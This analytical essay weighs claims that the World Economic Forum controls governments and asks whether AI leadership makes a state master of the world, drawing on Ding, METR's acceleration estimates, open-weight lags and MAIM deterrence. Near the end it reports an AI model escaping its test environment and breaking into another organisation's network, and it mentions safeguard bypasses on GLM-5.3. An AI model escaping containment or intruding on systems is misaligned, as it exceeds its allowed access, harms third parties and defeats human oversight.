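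The nearest thing is a boast Schwab made at Harvard in 2017, during an appearance covered by The Harvard Crimson. The Post Millennial's *Cabinet ministers dodge questions on Trudeau's ties to World Economic Forum* reports him saying that the Forum "penetrates" cabinets through its Young Global Leaders, and that at least half of Trudeau's cabinet belonged to the programme. InfluenceWatch gives a similar account. The verb is ugly, and the boast is good evidence that Schwab wanted influence and was proud of having it.

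The remark is weak evidence of control, because the programme's award does not seem to make recipients obedient. InfluenceWatch reports that Schwab also counted Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin among the programme's leaders, and the Forum later shut Russia out of Davos because of Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian Conservative politician who received the same award, calls Davos "an overpriced sales conference", according to Barth's Notes' *The World Economic Forum Conspiracy Worldview* (2022).

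Records of the Forum's dealings with the British government show ordinary lobbying and cooperation, which is less dramatic than either the boast or the theories. Parallel Parliament's *World Economic Forum* (2022) reproduces written answers from 2022 in which the Cabinet Office said that officials had worked with the Forum on trade, ocean plastics and digital issues. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, the business ministry sat on a Forum council about regulation. But the Cabinet Office also said that it kept no central record of all formal contact with the Forum, so it is hard for an outsider to measure how much influence the Forum has.

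Schwab is partly responsible for the confusion. Nordangard quotes him telling a 2021 meeting in Dubai that people must imagine the future, design it, "and then you have to execute". Roth (2021), in *The Great Reset. Restratification for lives, livelihoods, and the planet*, argues that the Forum nurtures such "control illusions", and that they are barely smarter than the conspiracy theories and help to feed them. Roth seems right, since Schwab and his wildest critics both talk as if the Forum could steer history.

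### Criticism that needs no conspiracy

Some of the Forum's most serious critics reject the conspiracy theories outright. In January 2023, Thomas Fazi argued on the British opinion site UnHerd that the Forum is very open about its agenda, and that the agenda itself is the problem. He objected to "multistakeholder governance", in which companies and other non-governmental bodies join governments in making global decisions.

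Ivan Wecke, a political scientist, made the fullest case for concern in openDemocracy's *Conspiracy theories aside, there is something fishy about the Great Reset*, which Resilience reprinted in 2021. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Forum drew up a 600-page proposal for changing how the world is governed, in which governments would be one voice among many and not always the "final arbiter". Wecke argues that companies would become the main players and governments would have a smaller role. Voters, who can remove a government, have no say over who represents a company. His example from technology is a United Nations plan for a high-level body on digital cooperation. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the Forum took part in the preparatory discussions, and more than 170 civil society groups signed a letter against the plan, fearing that the big firms would regulate themselves.

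The World Economic Forum's standard reply is that it decides nothing. Its *Making sense of Davos* (2012) describes the annual meeting as "not a decision-making body. Nor is it a conspiracy". Before the 2023 meeting, Paul Smyke, a member of the Forum's executive committee, went further in the Washington Examiner's *Davos explains itself* (2023), saying, "We literally do not have an agenda". The 2012 description is fair, but Smyke's claim is hard to believe because the Forum had called for a new social contract less than three years earlier.

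Critics can overstate their case too. *Davos and its danger to Democracy*, from the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research group, calls the spread of this model a "silent global coup d'etat". It treats the voluntary targets in the Paris Agreement as a sign of the model's growing influence, although governments negotiated that agreement themselves. The institute has since added a disclaimer to the article, complaining that people obsessed with conspiracies keep citing its work.

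A simpler objection is about who funds the Forum. About 1,000 large companies do, according to Christensen and Au, and a Forum committee chooses them. When TNI examined the board, half of its 24 members were serving corporate executives and only one could be said to represent civil society. This matters for AI because firms that build the technology also pay for the meetings where officials discuss how to regulate it. Smyke answered that labour leaders, charities and several dozen young people attend too, and that the Forum would stream over 70% of the 2023 programme live. Streaming is a decent answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't give viewers the chance to talk to ministers informally, as attendees can.

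Smyke defended the Forum's dealings with autocracies by saying that it exists so that people who disagree can talk. When the interviewer asked why China could still come but Russia could not, he declined to say where the line was. His defence works for a debate, which needs opponents. It works less well for Dubai, where the Forum also lends its name to its hosts, as a founding partner of their summit and by cooperating with a state-backed foundation on a centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

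Other critics think the Forum's advice is too vague to matter. Rempel Garner dismissed the Great Reset as "an overwrought leftist article", and the "master" sentence has the same weakness, since a minister could not draft a policy from it. Smyke replied that the Forum isn't a think tank and does not try to tell central bankers, for example, what to do. According to Delivorias, its defenders value it for getting business, charities and politicians to discuss shared problems. That is a reasonable purpose, but it fits poorly with Schwab's habit of telling governments that they must lead or lose. The Forum could still have real influence even if its advice is vague, because companies may be paying mainly for access.

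The Forum's leadership has since conceded part of the argument. Larry Fink, who heads the investment firm BlackRock and became the Forum's interim co-chair after Schwab left, planned to open the 2026 meeting by asking whether anyone outside the room would care, according to Axios' *BlackRock chief Larry Fink warns Davos* (2026). He told Hoffman (2026), in *BlackRock’s Larry Fink says Davos feels ‘out of step’ to many*, that there was "truth in that critique" of Davos as a gathering of elites. Fink was more specific than Schwab about who stands to gain from AI, naming "the owners of models, data, and infrastructure". Hoffman noted that BlackRock invests heavily in that infrastructure.

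## Does leading in AI make a state master of the world?

Leading in AI probably makes a state richer and better armed, but nothing up to December 2026 suggests that it makes any state master of the world. The best public models are only a few months ahead of models that anyone can download. Companies build the best models and decide who may use them, but do not fully control them. The main reason to doubt this answer is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could turn a short lead into a long one.

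"Master of the world" could mean at least three things. A state might have the largest and most productive economy, be able to defeat or coerce any other state, or write the rules and technical standards that everyone else follows. The United States came close to all three after 1945, but each requires something different. Wealth comes from millions of firms using a technology well. Military dominance could come from a single weapon that nobody else has, while rules work only if other countries accept them.

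### Putin's version of the claim

More than five years before Schwab, Vladimir Putin made a blunter claim. On 1 September 2017, the Russian president spoke by live video to 16,000 selected schools and called AI the future of all humankind. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said, as quoted in WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017). He was talking about AI alone, and he didn't qualify his claim as Schwab did with "in some way".

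Putin then softened his claim slightly. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported that he did not want anyone to monopolise the field, and that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology. The offer is less generous than it sounds, because Russia sells nuclear power stations to other countries but not nuclear weapons. A leader that shares on those terms chooses its customers and can set rules for them by keeping them dependent on it for fuel and repairs. If Putin was right about the power that leading in AI brings, Russia is badly placed, because none of the leading models in late 2026 is Russian.

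### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Putin did not explain how leading in AI would let a state rule the world. Schwab's explanation is that Britain and then the United States rose by leading industrial revolutions. This resembles leading-sector theory in political science. A leading sector is a new industry that grows to become a country's largest. The state that develops it first takes most of the profits while its rivals catch up, and turns those profits into power. If this is how states rise, AI could be the next such industry, and being early matters a great deal.

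In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the theory. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which almost every industry can use. They raise productivity only after a long period of diffusion through the economy. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, a paper on the same cases, Ding argues that diffusion depends on institutions that widen the base of engineering skills, so a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

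Britain is the first of Ding's cases. He told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that cotton textiles were its leading sector, but that he found diffusion "much more central". Drezner (2025), summarising the reason in *Book Review Roundtable*, writes that British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, who could put machinery to use well beyond the cotton mills.

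The American case is harder for leading-sector theory to explain. Germany had the standout industry of the second industrial revolution, chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain before the First World War. *Book Review* (2025), a blogger's summary of Ding's book, credits American institutions that spread electricity and mechanised production through almost every part of the economy.

Japan is Ding's best case because people made the leading-sector prediction in advance and it failed. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the top economic power through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it never did. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that the United States had far more software engineers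 and computer scientists, and so got computers into ordinary workplaces. But Japan also had a financial crash around 1990 and about half as many people as the United States, so slow computerisation may be only part of the reason.

Ding's book examines only three cases, although the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* notes that it also uses statistical analysis. His account still fits the historical record better than Schwab's, at least for wealth. It implies that a country whose AI models are three months behind, but whose hospitals and factories all use them, could do better than the country that built the best models.

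Ding's argument applies less to military dominance, because Ding explains how economies overtake each other over decades, while a weapon can matter within a day. AI may also spread differently from electricity. An AI agent that writes software does some of the work of the engineers Ding thinks a country needs, so a shortage of engineers may hold latecomers back less than it used to.

### The case for a decisive lead

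A short lead could still decide which state dominates if AI can improve AI. Before giving outsiders access to its strongest model, a laboratory can use it to design the next one. If this speeds up the research, the next model arrives sooner and is even better at research. Rivals can do the same, but with weaker models, so they may gain less from each round and fall further behind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and that its owner copies 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

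They describe two levels of military advantage that could follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, perhaps through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent too, making the state something like master of the world. AI might find every missile submarine, for instance, or make missile defence work well enough that nobody could strike back.

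Some evidence suggests that the loop has started. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had staff working inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been climbing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and put the 95% confidence interval at 1.5–2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, reads it as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the same loop.)

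The headline estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

AI is also weaker at some parts of research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If people still have to choose what to work on, they will limit how fast AI can speed up its own development.

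### Would rivals allow it?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think that a state could use AI to build ever better AI and gain a strategic monopoly unopposed. Rivals would see the attempt as a threat to their survival, whether it succeeded or the AI escaped control, and would act to stop it. They could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre would add years and enormous cost, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

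The objection is serious, but the paper's own historical examples partly undercut it. Two of its examples of preventive action are attacks that never happened. Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both got the bomb. The paper's example of real sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and delayed the programme without ending it.

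Deterrence also requires rivals to know when to act. AI research speeds up gradually and inside labs, so it is harder to detect than a missile launch. Even with METR's unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. A foreign intelligence agency would probably do worse, and might strike too late or hit something harmless. The threat of sabotage makes a bid for dominance more dangerous and probably slower, but it is not a reliable way to prevent one.

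The early history of nuclear weapons is another reason to doubt that leading in AI would make a state master of the world. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of much of eastern Europe in those years. Sole possession of the decisive weapon did not make the United States master even of Europe, though a more ruthless government might have gained more from it.

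### How big was the lead in late 2026?

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December and found when a public closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

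The leading closed models are American, so Kimi's lag is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. It is rough because Chinese companies have closed models too, and Raschka could not count any private models that laboratories may have.

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by more in cybersecurity than in general abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap across general abilities since January at four months.

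Public models show little sign that these lags are growing, as we would expect if AI research were already putting the leaders out of reach. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

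But a lag that stays the same in months can still grow in capability, because the leader covers more ground in each month as progress speeds up. METR's time horizon gives a feel for the sizes involved. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, so a lead of *m* months multiplies task length by 2^(*m*/3.6):

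- A three-month lead gives 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. If the leader can manage a 24-hour task, the follower can manage one of about 13 hours.
- A lead of 6.5 months gives 2^(6.5/3.6), or about 3.5, and the follower manages about 7 hours.

This is only an illustration, because it combines Raschka's lag on a general index and Epoch's lag on a cybersecurity index with a growth rate that METR measured mostly on software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids the mismatch by measuring the lag on METR's own data, and finds a lag of 4.4 months and a factor of 1.74. Its factor is smaller despite the longer lag because it uses a longer doubling time for closed models, 5.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of about 2.3.

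Being able to do tasks two or three times as long is a useful advantage, but it doesn't look like mastery. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, points out that either kind of model can do jobs that take less than eight hours. A six-month lead in hacking is more worrying, since an attacker might need only one good opportunity.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the gap in scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on both the quality of a country's AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. If they are right, the United States could be well ahead economically even if Chinese models were equally good. Ding's objection would still apply, because companies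 have to find useful work for the chips.

### Do states or companies hold the lead?

The American government does not own most of those chips, and it does not own the models. This became hard to overlook in early December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

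Intelligence agencies have spent decades looking for secrets of this kind. In this case, two companies had one and decided what the public would learn, though they told the US government first. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the British agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

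So the American state benefited from the lead through the cooperation of companies. It has laws, courts and an army, and could presumably compel them if they refused, but so far it has asked for less. The White House's framework for reviewing certain closed models before release is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

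Company power of this sort may not last long either. Two laboratories found the weaknesses independently, so a third could well do the same. Anthropic had already seen how quickly others catch up. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, so that trusted defenders could start early. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which has similarly strong abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making it look careless, but the spread of the ability fits Epoch's figures fairly well.

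The response to the cryptography problem also shows that the power to set rules can come from something other than leading in AI. Both companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, wrote those standards after years of public competition and review, and other countries use them largely because cryptographers trust the process.

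### Does the leader control what it builds?

A state or company can lead its rivals in AI and still lack mastery in Schwab's other sense, which is keeping the technology under control. An incident in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates this. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how an AI model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The Next Web attributes the breach to OpenAI and reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself.

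Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has reason to make such events sound dramatic. The incident also doesn't prove that the model had aims of its own, since the model may have been pursuing its assigned task by whatever route worked. But one of the world's leading laboratories failed to keep a model inside a test, and the victim got help from a model months behind the best.

The problem gets worse as the lead becomes more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people run the research loop at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They also think officials who fear defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. On their account, the route to a strategic monopoly is also the one most likely to leave nobody, not even the winner, in charge.

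On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

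Burnham is trying to set rules for AI although Britain does not build the leading models. That is possible in principle, but the leading countries and companies have to agree, and each will want proof that the others are complying. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because a treaty without verification would be toothless. Burnham's independent checks are meant to help with verification. Anthropic let outside inspectors from METR in for eleven weeks, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most useful, which suggests that a company might cooperate with such checks only partly.
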